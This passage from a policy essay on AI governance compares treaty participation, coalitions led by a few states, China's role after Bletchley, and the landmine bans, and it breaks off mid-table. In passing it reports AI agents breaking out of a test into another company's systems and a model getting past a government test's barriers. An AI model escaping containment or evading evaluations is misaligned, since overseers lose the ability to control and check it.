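A treaty's depth also has several parts, and not all of them deter governments from ratifying. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) counted the ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006, allowing for how long each had been open. They compared treaties with and without each feature, holding the other features constant.

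| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30 percent fewer |
| Monitoring | 6 percent more (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | 6 percent more (not statistically significant) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29 percent more |
| Assistance open to all members | 79 percent more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648 percent more |
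| Its own secretariat | 34 percent fewer |

They expected monitoring and enforcement to deter states from joining, and a secretariat to attract them, but found neither effect. They concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more states to join, particularly if it includes help for poorer members.

This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants an AI agreement with inspections, but Bernauer and colleagues admit that monitoring and enforcement in environmental treaties may be mostly nominal, in which case governments had little to fear. They could also study only treaties that negotiators finished. And they count every ratification equally, whereas an AI agreement depends heavily on two countries.

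The Kyoto Protocol on climate change illustrates the last problem. It had specific targets, monitoring and enforcement, and 109 countries had ratified it in the data. China was among them, but as a developing country it had no numerical target. The United States stayed out. Its Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that required cuts from rich countries and none from developing ones. Gilligan recommends, for good reasons, giving states different obligations, but in this case doing so brought in China and gave the United States a reason to refuse. An AI agreement that required less of China would probably meet the same objection in Washington.

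### Making it costly to stay outside

Under sequential construction, outsiders join once they want the rule. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that they may join without ever wanting it. The usual theory of international institutions, which goes back to Robert Keohane, holds that states join because membership makes them better off. Gruber asked what situation membership is better than. In Moe's account of the argument, in *Power and Political Institutions*, once a few important states create an institution, everyone else can join or stay out, but nobody can return to a world without it.

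Suppose a state's position is worth 5 to it before a group forms. Once the group exists, the state gets 3 if it joins and 2 if it stays outside. It joins without being forced to, but is still 2 worse off than before the group formed. If staying outside is worth 4 instead, the state stays out and resents the group for its loss of 1.

The argument needs two conditions. First, the founders must be able to gain without the state in question, since otherwise it can stop them by refusing. According to a synopsis of Gruber's book *Ruling the World* (2000) at the bookseller Powell's, many of the institution's beneficiaries would go on benefiting even if the losers opted out. Second, the founders' going ahead must make staying outside worse than joining. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, similarly describes the founders' power as the ability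 to remove the status quo from the available options. He adds that a state fairly content with having no institution also carries extra weight in the bargaining.

Gruber's main cases are European monetary cooperation, where France and Germany led and Italy and Britain followed, and the North American Free Trade Agreement. It is difficult to prove that a government joined against its own preferences, and specialists disagree about Canada. Moe places Canada with the United States among the founders of the North American agreement, but Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, had listed it with Mexico among the governments that "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the agreement. Moe concedes that it is difficult to work out what each country expected to gain. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join,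 but disagreed with his explanation for the growing number and strength of international institutions.

#### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is probably the best fit for Gruber's argument outside trade and money. The G7 leaders created it at their 1989 Paris summit, with fifteen countries and the European Commission as members. Within a year it had issued forty recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Neither Russia nor China helped write them.

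In June 2000 the members published a list of fifteen "non-cooperative" countries and territories, most of them outsiders, including Russia. They told their own banks to take special care with business from those places, which made transactions slower and more expensive. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in October 2002 and became a member in June 2003. China, which was never on the list, became an observer in 2005, passed its own law in 2006 and joined in 2007.

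So within two decades, Russia and China had adopted rules that a Western club wrote without them. Both of Gruber's conditions held. The founders could clean up their own banks without Russia or China, and a country that traded in dollars and euros couldn't easily do without those banks. The founders also went further than Gruber's theory requires, because they used the list as a deliberate penalty, while Gruber thought outsiders could lose simply because the group existed. Russia and China also had their own reasons to adopt the rules. The Chinese government, for instance, wanted to trace money that corrupt officials had taken abroad, and might have tightened its laws anyway.

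The members were less successful in changing conduct than in changing laws. A government that joins a body it dislikes has an incentive to pass the required laws, collect the benefits of membership and enforce those laws as little as it can without being penalized. Since 2013 the task force has rated countries separately on their laws and on the results. Its 2022 review found satisfactory laws in about three-quarters of the countries it had assessed, but much weaker results.

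Compliance has also been poor in the founding countries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and wrote to more than 3,700 firms that sell this service. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for the identity documents that the rules require. Firms in tax havens, which the rich countries had spent years threatening, followed the rules more often than firms in the rich countries, and American firms were among the worst. Threatening outsiders apparently did more for compliance than membership in the group that set the rules.

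Iran and North Korea have been on the blacklist for years without satisfying the members. Other sanctions had already cut both off from most of Western finance, so the list could do them little further harm. Members can also reverse admission, as they did when they suspended Russia in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine.

### When enough governments adopt a norm

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a less material kind of pressure in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners and a few sympathetic governments first have to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this critical mass is rarely smaller than a third of all states. A cascade then begins, in which governments adopt the norm mainly because others have, to gain legitimacy or protect their reputation, even without much pressure at home. Eventually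 people take the norm for granted.

Finnemore and Sikkink added a second condition about which states adopt the norm. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them, and which ones are critical depends on the subject. In the case of landmines, which they treated as a norm cascade, a government that made or used mines mattered far more than one that had never owned any.

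A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 countries. The New Delhi Declaration, which demands little, has passed that threshold with the support of 87 countries. Stricter texts have fallen well short of it. Ten countries backed the Bletchley testing statement, and 35 backed the latest military AI statement.

The critical states are a larger obstacle. If the norm concerns the most powerful models, the United States and China are both critical, and a hundred signatures from countries without advanced developers can't replace either of them. According to the theory, other states can put pressure on a critical state that holds out, as long as its leaders care what other governments think. Concern for reputation might move Chinese officials, who have put effort into presenting China as a responsible partner for poorer countries. But they can earn that reputation most quickly by signing declarations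 and attending meetings, and testing a Chinese company's models more strictly wouldn't add much to it. A cascade works best for conduct that outsiders can see, and they can't see most of what AI developers do before a release.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has made the most developed proposal for starting AI governance with a small group. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

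He first set out the plan in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and called it an "entente". Democracies would secure a lead in AI by controlling the supply of chips and use that lead to gain military superiority. They would offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported them. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better by accepting the same offer. This is very close to Gruber's argument, because the coalition makes staying out worse until joining becomes the better of two bad options.

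By January 2026, Amodei was arguing that democracies had to outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He set out the fullest version in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes that members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and coordinate their safety rules. At home, he wants governments to require outside tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed.

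The coalition would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to contain and outcompete repressive governments. His plan could therefore succeed even if a rival never joined, but that outcome would count as a failure here, because the question is whether the rival ends up following the rules.

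Starting with a small group and admitting others later calls for founders that want strict rules. The United States would have to lead this coalition, and it isn't especially strict. Amodei considers the Trump administration's order on voluntary early access to models a step in the right direction but wants to go further. Washington has pursued only the supply-chain part of Amodei's plan, through Pax Silica. A coalition can deny chips to China for years without setting any safety rule for China to adopt.

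The entry conditions are another difficulty. Members would have to reject the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. There are good moral reasons for this, but it means that membership requires much more than following the safety rules. Chinese leaders might be willing to have dangerous models tested but still refuse to give up surveillance that they believe keeps them in power. In the payoff example, joining might then be worth 1 to China rather than 3, and it would stay out even if staying out were worth only 2. A separate agreement on testing, without the political conditions, would be much easier to join.

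The benefits of membership also have to be dependable. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government deciding whether to commit to American AI will notice that Washington can suddenly cut off access. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, which is sympathetic to Pax Silica, warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

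#### Does one careless outsider undo the coalition's work?

Some dangers, which economists call weakest-link risks, depend mainly on the least careful actor. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies to Amodei on these grounds. A biological weapon designed with the help of an advanced model would threaten people whichever side their government is on, and a failure of control would not stop at the coalition's borders either. Ryan adds that inspectors need to see what happens where the risks are, which may well be outside the coalition, and that governments are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Ryan would rather give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider membership.

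In the last column of the seven-state table, where only the least careful state counts, the danger stays at 9 with a club of three or six but falls to 5 under the lax treaty among all seven. Gilligan's solution of going easy on the reluctant state makes sense for pollution, because the other states can make up the difference. They can't do that with a weakest-link danger, although persuading the last state to move from 9 to 7 would still do more good than any further tightening among the careful ones.

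The objection is strong, but it doesn't defeat the whole proposal. A careless developer is more dangerous with a powerful model than with a weak one, and American companies make the most powerful models. If the weakest link today is an American company, a rule that binds only coalition members would cover it. Members would also have time to prepare for what others will build later. For instance, they could repair vulnerable software before hostile groups obtained models able to exploit it.

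How much time they would have is uncertain. Amodei argues that a country three years behind in AI would be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But in January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said Chinese technology was only months behind (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool*, 2026). A lead of a few months is long enough to fix some software but far too short to rebuild a country's defences against disease. It also gives members a reason to skimp on their own safety rules, because every month of testing uses up part of the lead.

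Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a related criticism in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy is flawed even from the standpoint of American security. He thinks developers are closer to building AI that outperforms people than to knowing how to control it, so the country that wins the race may be the first to lose control. This is an argument against racing more than against small groups, and it would not apply to a coalition whose members slowed down together. But Amodei's coalition is supposed to both keep the lead and make everyone careful, and these goals will sometimes conflict.

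#### A rival with its own chips and market

Go-it-alone power worked on Russia's banks because they had few alternatives to Western banks. China has a large domestic market for AI and companies that build advanced models. It also makes its own chips, though its best are behind the best American designs, and it can sell to countries that want neither coalition's politics. Staying outside may therefore be worth closer to 4 than to 2 for China.

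Denying China chips makes staying outside the coalition less attractive for a while. It also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop replacements, and if they succeed, staying outside becomes more attractive than it was at the start. The existing chip controls may or may not have had this effect, but timing matters a great deal to the theory, because founders with go-it-alone power have to offer terms while the outsider still needs the coalition. Amodei proposes to tighten the controls now and admit less aligned countries later, by which time China may need the coalition less.

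China can also make the founders worse off by retaliating, which weakens Gruber's assumption that the founding states gain whether or not others join. Washington has been scaling back its threats to keep adversaries from crippling vital parts of the American economy, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. The members of the Financial Action Task Force never had to worry that Russia would stop their factories in response to a blacklist.

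The same reasoning applies when the United States is the outsider. A group led by Europeans or by China could write strict rules for testing, but it could hardly make the United States worse off outside the group than inside it, because American companies have the strongest models and a very large market at home. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China started, has this problem.

A coalition could still influence companies in a rival country that never joins. If members required outside tests for every advanced model sold in their markets, Chinese companies would have to comply to sell there, just as foreign banks had to identify their customers to deal in dollars. The coalition would have no such leverage over models that the companies used only in China or whose weights they published for anyone to download.

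## Does helping to write the rules make a state likelier to follow them?

Amodei's coalition would write its rules first and ask China to accept them later. In 2023, before the Bletchley summit, some researchers instead recommended involving China before any rules were written. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, held a small workshop on what the summit should try to achieve, and kept most participants anonymous so that they could speak freely. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, summarises the participants' views without presenting them as a consensus.

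### The case for an early invitation

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. International rules will probably fail if they never cover China, because careless development there could threaten every other country. Export controls on chips would probably only delay this.
2. Few other forums would do. The G7, the OECD and American-led meetings leave China out by default, and the UN may struggle to make progress.
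3. Outsiders can influence Chinese policy. Prominent Chinese academics had just signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Chinese representatives were signalling interest in global governance.
4. Chinese leaders are likelier to adopt a framework if they can legitimately see China as one of its creators, which is harder if others start without it.
5. The opening will close. As China writes its own rules and takes public positions, its policy will lose the "plasticity" it had in 2023.

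The argument for inviting China early rather than late needs both the claim about authorship and the claim about timing, and either could be true without the other. If China cares about authorship but its policy stays open for years, a host could start with allies and let China help rewrite the text later. Garfinkel and Heim offered little evidence for either claim beyond the judgement of people who followed Chinese policy.

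The prediction that the opening would close quickly now looks doubtful. Chinese regulators published a safety framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026, adding more alarming risks as they went. The Chinese view of who should write the rules may have hardened, though. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024) wrote that China had stayed out of Western AI coalitions to keep its distance from norm-setting centred on the West. They also wrote that China was no longer just following international rules and was joining the rule-makers. They were writing after the Seoul summit, so exclusion may have contributed to this attitude, but China had preferred to negotiate through the UN long before that.

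One workshop participant opposed inviting China at all, because its presence might make other governments and organisations less keen to attend, add disagreement, and leave some subjects undiscussed. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings could partly solve this, and Britain did something similar at Bletchley. The American vice president and the heads of the leading companies came, so the worry about attendance proved unfounded. The worry that China's presence would limit what governments could agree has held up better, since the statement on testing, which they produced without China, was more specific than the general declaration they signed with it.

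Side meetings are meant to preserve the argument that helping to write rules makes a state likelier to follow them, but they also weaken it. A government that helps write the general text while others write the specific text has little reason to see itself as a co-author of the specific text, which is the part that matters.

### How taking part might change conduct

A government might obey a rule partly because it chose the rule. This is hard to test on states, since those that help write a rule usually wanted it anyway. *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, reports a laboratory experiment that avoids this problem. Subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. Groups voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer decided at random whether to count the votes or impose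 a policy. Subjects playing under the fine cooperated more when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after the researchers controlled for how each person had voted.

So authorship can matter in itself, at least for individuals. But these subjects couldn't escape the fine, whereas a government that breaks an AI declaration usually faces no penalty. States can also adopt rules they didn't write, as Russia and China did with the Financial Action Task Force's rules on money laundering.

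Perceived fairness also matters, because a government may resist a rule it considers sensible if it resents how others made it. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) say the Chinese position is that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risk. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei's September 2026 plan to slow the most advanced AI development. Carr argues that the plan casts China as the difficult last participant in a system that the United States and its allies build first, although China already has extensive AI rules of its own.

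*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports that Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's idea as "fearmongering". An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) thought China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. In the same month, Chinese regulators were circulating their own warnings about loss of control. The disagreement may still be about the content of the proposal rather than who proposed it, because Amodei wanted to slow development down and the Chinese regulators did not. Officials who dislike a proposal also have a reason to complain about the procedure instead.

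Repeated contact can also change people's minds. CISS (2026) reports that Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. The talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and what each side means by its terms. A Chinese participant writes in CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. But people who attend such meetings for years probably cared about the subject already, and the talks began without any summit, four years before Bletchley.

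This kind of contact also happens in forums that China leads. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a global system centred on the UN. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project for the World Internet Conference, and staff from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax took part alongside European academics. If helping to write a text makes a country likelier to accept it, this should apply to Britain as well as China, but the involvement of a couple of academics from British universities is a very weak form of British authorship.

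Finally, an invitation can give particular people more influence at home. A scientist who warns of disaster is harder to ignore once a vice minister has signed a declaration on the same subject. This can happen even if the government hasn't changed its mind, as long as it now needs people who can speak for it abroad.

### Johnston's study of China in security forums

Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) is the most careful attempt to find out whether such processes changed Chinese policy. Johnston asked why China became more cooperative in arms control and regional security talks between 1980 and 2000. He chose cases in which other governments had offered China little in return and made few threats, so that bargaining couldn't easily explain the change. He worked out what evidence each process should leave behind, then looked for it in Chinese writings, diplomatic records and interviews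 with officials.

Johnston found three processes: mimicking, social influence and persuasion. Newcomers mimic when they copy what others in a forum do because they need to get by there. After China joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, it had to train arms control specialists to do the work that other delegations did. Social influence leads a government to give way to win approval or avoid shame. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although it had tested far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia and a ban would make it harder to catch up. Johnston thought China's leaders did not want to be blamed for wrecking the treaty. Persuasion changes what people believe. Chinese diplomats at first suspected that the ASEAN Regional Forum, security talks among Asian and Pacific countries that began in 1994, was an American tool. Some of those who worked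 on it later argued at home for more talks of that kind.

The three processes should affect different kinds of conduct on AI. Mimicking can lead a government to set up an institute, and social influence can lead it to sign an agreement or behave well where others are watching. Only persuasion gives it much reason to insist on a test that no outsider will see.

Other scholars explain the same events as strategy. Avery Goldstein argued in *Rising to the Challenge* (2005) that Chinese leaders of the mid-1990s feared their neighbours would unite against them, and took part in regional forums partly to reassure them. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi argued from Communist Party texts that China joined such bodies partly to keep the United States from using them and to prevent the bodies from becoming strong. On Doshi's account, including a rival can weaken an institution from within, which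 is roughly what the dissenter at the GovAI workshop feared.

The interviews are another weakness, because Chinese diplomats had reasons to tell a foreign scholar that dialogue had persuaded them. Johnston's evidence for persuasion also comes mainly from a small group of people who dealt with one undemanding forum, so it doesn't show that the army or the party leadership changed its mind. His study ends in 2000, and China's later conduct in the South China Sea makes it hard to believe that persuasion spread very far. The case for social influence is stronger, because China gave something up by signing the test ban. But that was a single, visible act. Seismologists can detect nuclear explosions of almost any size, and nobody has an equivalent way to detect an AI developer skipping a safety test.

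### What changed in China after Bletchley

If taking part in the summit changed Chinese policy, the changes should come after November 2023 and resemble what China signed there, and people involved in the summit should have helped bring them about in China. The timing is the easiest to check. MIRI, an American institute that favours strict international limits on AI, collected Chinese statements from the years before and after the summit in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) follows the regulations since 2024. The table also draws on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a history of the institute, and *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column.

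| Date | Chinese statements about losing control of AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms: AI must always stay under human control |
| July 2023 | UN ambassador to the Security Council: AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and people must be able to stop it |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| September 2024 | Internet regulator's first safety framework: future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
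| September 2025 | Second edition: a sudden leap in intelligence might come first; new principle of preventing loss of control |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents: developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping: AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Third edition in circulation: AI may develop in a self-accelerating way |
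| November 2026 | Essay in the party's theory journal: AI could threaten human survival |

Bletchley can't have started the concern, because officials voiced it in 2021 and again four months before the summit. The detailed scenarios came after the summit, but they go well beyond the declaration's wording, so the regulators probably took them from the technical literature, which Chinese scientists read and contribute to. Improvements in AI models would explain the timing at least as well as diplomacy would.

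#### The safety institute

The best case for participation is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. After Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, several well-connected Chinese experts began to want one for China, including Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the idea's public champion.

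Progress was slow. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panellists to endorse the idea. The next month, the party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and the government seems to have settled the competition by backing a network that included most of them.

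These experts had worried about AI before Bletchley. According to Singer and colleagues, the summit and scientists' public statements in 2023 made the subject respectable enough for the experts to act on. This fits the idea that international forums raise the standing of certain people in their home countries.

The body they built is modest and mainly represents China abroad. It doesn't appear to test models itself, though some of its member institutions do. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but reverses the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. In Johnston's terms, this looks much more like mimicking than persuasion.

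It is also unclear how much the invitation itself contributed. Britain and the United States would presumably have announced their institutes even if China had not attended, and Chinese experts would have read about them. Leaving China out of the international network of institutes may even have helped, by showing Beijing that it needed a counterpart. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without formal international institutions, as long as people in each country find their own reasons to adopt them. If so, including a state early matters less than the GovAI argument implies.

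#### Company promises and laboratory frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to make the promise at first, but 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the time of the Paris summit. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then drew up a domestic version, and seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

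This is fairly good evidence that authorship affects adoption. The foreign idea had three Chinese signatories under its original name, and many more after a Chinese body rewrote it. But companies may also find it hard to refuse an alliance that their own ministry supervises, so official pressure, rather than a sense of ownership, could explain the larger number.

There is less evidence of it in practice. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had one available by launch. Many of the releases came before any pledge, and companies may test privately, as DeepSeek reportedly does, according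 to SCSP. Still, the nine companies include Z.AI and MiniMax, and outsiders would find it hard to tell from these figures that Chinese developers had promised anything.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, has produced a framework closer to what Western safety researchers want. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. One of Concordia's staff had helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after Bletchley and which three senior Chinese scientists helped oversee. The summit could plausibly have influenced the framework through a few people involved in both efforts. However, SCSP judges that China's specialists in extreme risks have far less authority than its security and industrial ministries, and a laboratory's framework doesn't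 bind the commercial developers.

#### Laws and standards

China's binding AI rules mostly have domestic origins. The 2023 regulation on generative AI required safety assessments, but regulators used them mainly to stop models producing politically sensitive content. In a September 2026 essay described by SCSP, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began a list of AI dangers with political security and the risk that a faked video of a leader might set off unrest. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials can expand political control and describe it in terms that foreigners read as AI safety.

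Several other steps in 2026 concern the reliability of AI models and liability for the harm they cause. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led project to measure problems such as data leaks and invented answers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains a Supreme People's Court opinion on liability. A person harmed by AI software has to show that the provider was at fault, but in its commentary the court expects more care from developers and providers as their systems become more autonomous. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. A government would need all of these measures to run a large AI industry, even if no summit had ever taken place.

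Rivalry and accidents explain much of the rest. The minister also warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A commentary on the website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, described this as a long-feared event and blamed it on an American policy that gave safety too little attention. A month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British government test, which is harder for an official to dismiss than a foreign declaration.

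#### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published an essay under the byline Qing Yuan that went further than earlier official writing. The writer said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The writer also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the passage in a shorter article eleven days later, so its editors evidently stood by it.

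According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the writer does not ask anyone to slow down. Many people in China, however, find talk of AI catastrophe remote and Western, according to the Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

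There is little sign that participation in Western-led summits produced the essay. The writer credits the UN, the G20 and groups such as BRICS with progress on AI governance, and doesn't name Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. But the idea of an intelligence explosion is Western, first described by the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The July commentary on the website cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a warning that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave at a conference in Shanghai, which shows one way such ideas reach Chinese writers. Contact with foreign scientists therefore probably influenced those writers, but a Chinese host provided at least some of that contact.

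The writer also objects to exclusion, complaining that certain countries bypass the UN to form small clubs, and that this, together with export controls, has reduced trust and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The complaint is consistent with the argument from fairness, but a Chinese official would say the same whatever the true reason. The proposed remedy is disappointing for anyone worried about loss of control, because the writer wants countries to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and let trust build from there.

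### The author that changed its mind

The United States had far more influence over the early texts than China did. It took part in the testing statement, announced an institute at the Bletchley summit and became the first chair of the international network. If helping to write rules made states stay committed to them, the United States should be the best example.

Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind much of Biden's AI policy. The American institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. Washington had committed $11 million to the network's work, but $3.8 million of that was to come through a foreign aid agency that the new administration had largely dismantled. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Trump continued the same policy in Shenzhen in November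 2026, when he rejected global rules.

The most likely explanation is that the particular officials who worked on the text lost their jobs. Their successors had no stake in it and some reason to dislike it as the work of political opponents. Participation might have a longer effect in China, where the same party and leader have stayed in power throughout. But the Chinese officials who took part were mostly not the ones who decide how strictly to regulate Chinese companies, so this continuity may not make much difference.

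American conduct changed less than American diplomacy. Testing before release continued, presumably because officials saw a use for it whether or not they liked the declarations that recommended it. China has kept signing declarations, but published test results there remain rare. In both countries, therefore, the declarations are a poor guide to what developers do.

Washington has also been willing to make agreements with China alone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what it calls "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the American treasury secretary's account of a further agreement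 in Shenzhen. That agreement extends a narrower understanding between Biden and Xi, reached in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

Neither power has to accept a text that someone else drafted in these talks, which may be part of their appeal. The promises are also easy to keep. Neither government agreed to slow down, and China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail. Neither has said whether keeping a person involved in military decisions means a commander who weighs each strike or an operator who approves hundreds an hour.

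## Did the landmine and cluster munition bans change the powers that stayed out?

Washington and Beijing can deal directly with each other and so avoid texts that other governments wrote. Twice since the 1990s, mostly smaller governments have taken the opposite course, writing a strict ban on a weapon without waiting for the major military powers and hoping the powers would follow. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits weapons that scatter small explosives over a wide area, many of which fail to go off and lie in the ground like mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty, so their conduct is a fair test of whether a rule can influence states that never accepted it.

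### How two groups of governments left the UN talks

Governments usually negotiate about such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each member a veto. In May 1996 they agreed on a revised protocol that limited how armies could use mines but did not ban them. Governments that wanted a ban met in Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

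The invitation set the aim and the deadline before negotiations began. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could take full part in the final negotiations, though others could attend as observers. Delegates met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text. On 3 December, 122 countries signed the treaty, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pressed for the ban.

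The United States had first tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another body that works by consensus, which included Russia and China. When that failed, American negotiators went to Oslo as full participants. They asked to keep mines in South Korea, to exempt the antipersonnel mines that American forces packed together with anti-tank mines, to delay some duties for up to nine years, and to make it easier to withdraw from the treaty in wartime. The other governments refused, and the Americans left the day before the conference adopted the text.

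The powers excluded themselves. Nobody barred the United States, and any of the five could still join either treaty by its own decision. However, a government that thought mines were legitimate could not both argue for them and have a vote. The two bans are good evidence of what happens when willing states go ahead with a text that the powers dislike, but not of whether a state that others have shut out behaves worse out of resentment.

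Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions after the UN convention's members failed in November 2006 to agree on negotiating a ban. In February 2007, 46 governments declared in Oslo that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. This time the United States stayed away and accepted no part of the treaty, but it lobbied its allies, who softened the text by obtaining a clause that lets members take part in military operations alongside non-members.

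### The same weapons with the powers in the room

Because governments negotiated about both weapons in both ways, the results can be set side by side.

| | Under the UN convention, by consensus | In a separate treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Mines: date | May 1996 | September 1997 |
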